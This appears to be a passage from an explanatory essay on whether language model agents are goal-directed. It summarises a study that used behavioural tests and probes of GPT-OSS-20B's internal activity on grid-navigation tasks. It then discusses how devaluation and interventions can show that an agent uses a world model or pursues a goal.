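Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model. It received a grid as text, reasoned in writing and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. It chose the best move less often on larger grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a bias towards one direction.

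The most revealing tests used a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect, but could not confirm, that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, could trace their own agent's tendency to collect useless keys to its training.

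They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and a linear probe less than 40%. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but on average they placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. Another probe was trained to predict the next ten moves from the model's activity. Before the written reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, it predicted the first move more accurately (66.5%) but long sequences less accurately.

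On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from a poor picture of the grid and not from failing to pursue the goal. If this is right, it solves part of the problem of inferring a goal when beliefs are unknown, because the observer can read the beliefs separately. But some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the reconstructed maps accounted for fewer of the model's moves than the real grid did, about 82% against 87%. They did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, though this also gives each move more ways to count as right.

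Interventions were less successful than in Sokoban. Changing the model's activity at a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, did not change its moves. The researchers could change its moves only by intervening in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The map is present at the points the probes examined, but nobody has shown that the model uses it there.

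### Having a model, using it and having a goal

It is hard to show that an agent has no model. A rat that fails a devaluation test may still know that the lever brings food, just as some of Konovalov and Krajbich's participants knew a task's structure but didn't use it. Probes can also miss a model. Arghal and colleagues would have found little sign of a map if they had tried only linear probes. An agent that consists of a small table is an exception, because an engineer can read all of it.

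To show that an agent *uses* a model, an experimenter has to change a prediction and see the choice change. Devaluation and rewiring do this from outside the agent, provided that the agent learns of the change separately from making the choice and has no existing habit for it. Bush and colleagues changed the prediction inside the agent. A goal-conditioned Q-learner would fail both kinds of test, even if an observer could recover an accurate world model from its choices.

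Finding the goal takes a further step. In Bush and colleagues' successful interventions, the network changed its route and still solved the puzzle, which suggests that the route was a means to something else, but doesn't show what, since training always rewarded the same result. The model's behaviour also revealed its attraction to the useless key. The probes for the map looked for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal, so they would not have revealed this attraction.

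Even devaluation can mislead someone trying to identify an agent's goal. Suppose an engineer makes the squeak in cell 4 painful, with a reward of −1. From cell 3, walking to the exit is now worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so the planner stays away. This shows that the planner expected the squeak, but the squeak was never part of its goal. To test whether an agent was pursuing an outcome, the experimenter should make the outcome worthless without making it unpleasant. Making the exit worthless removes the planner's reason to walk to it, whereas the squeak was already worthless when the planner walked over the squeaky floor.
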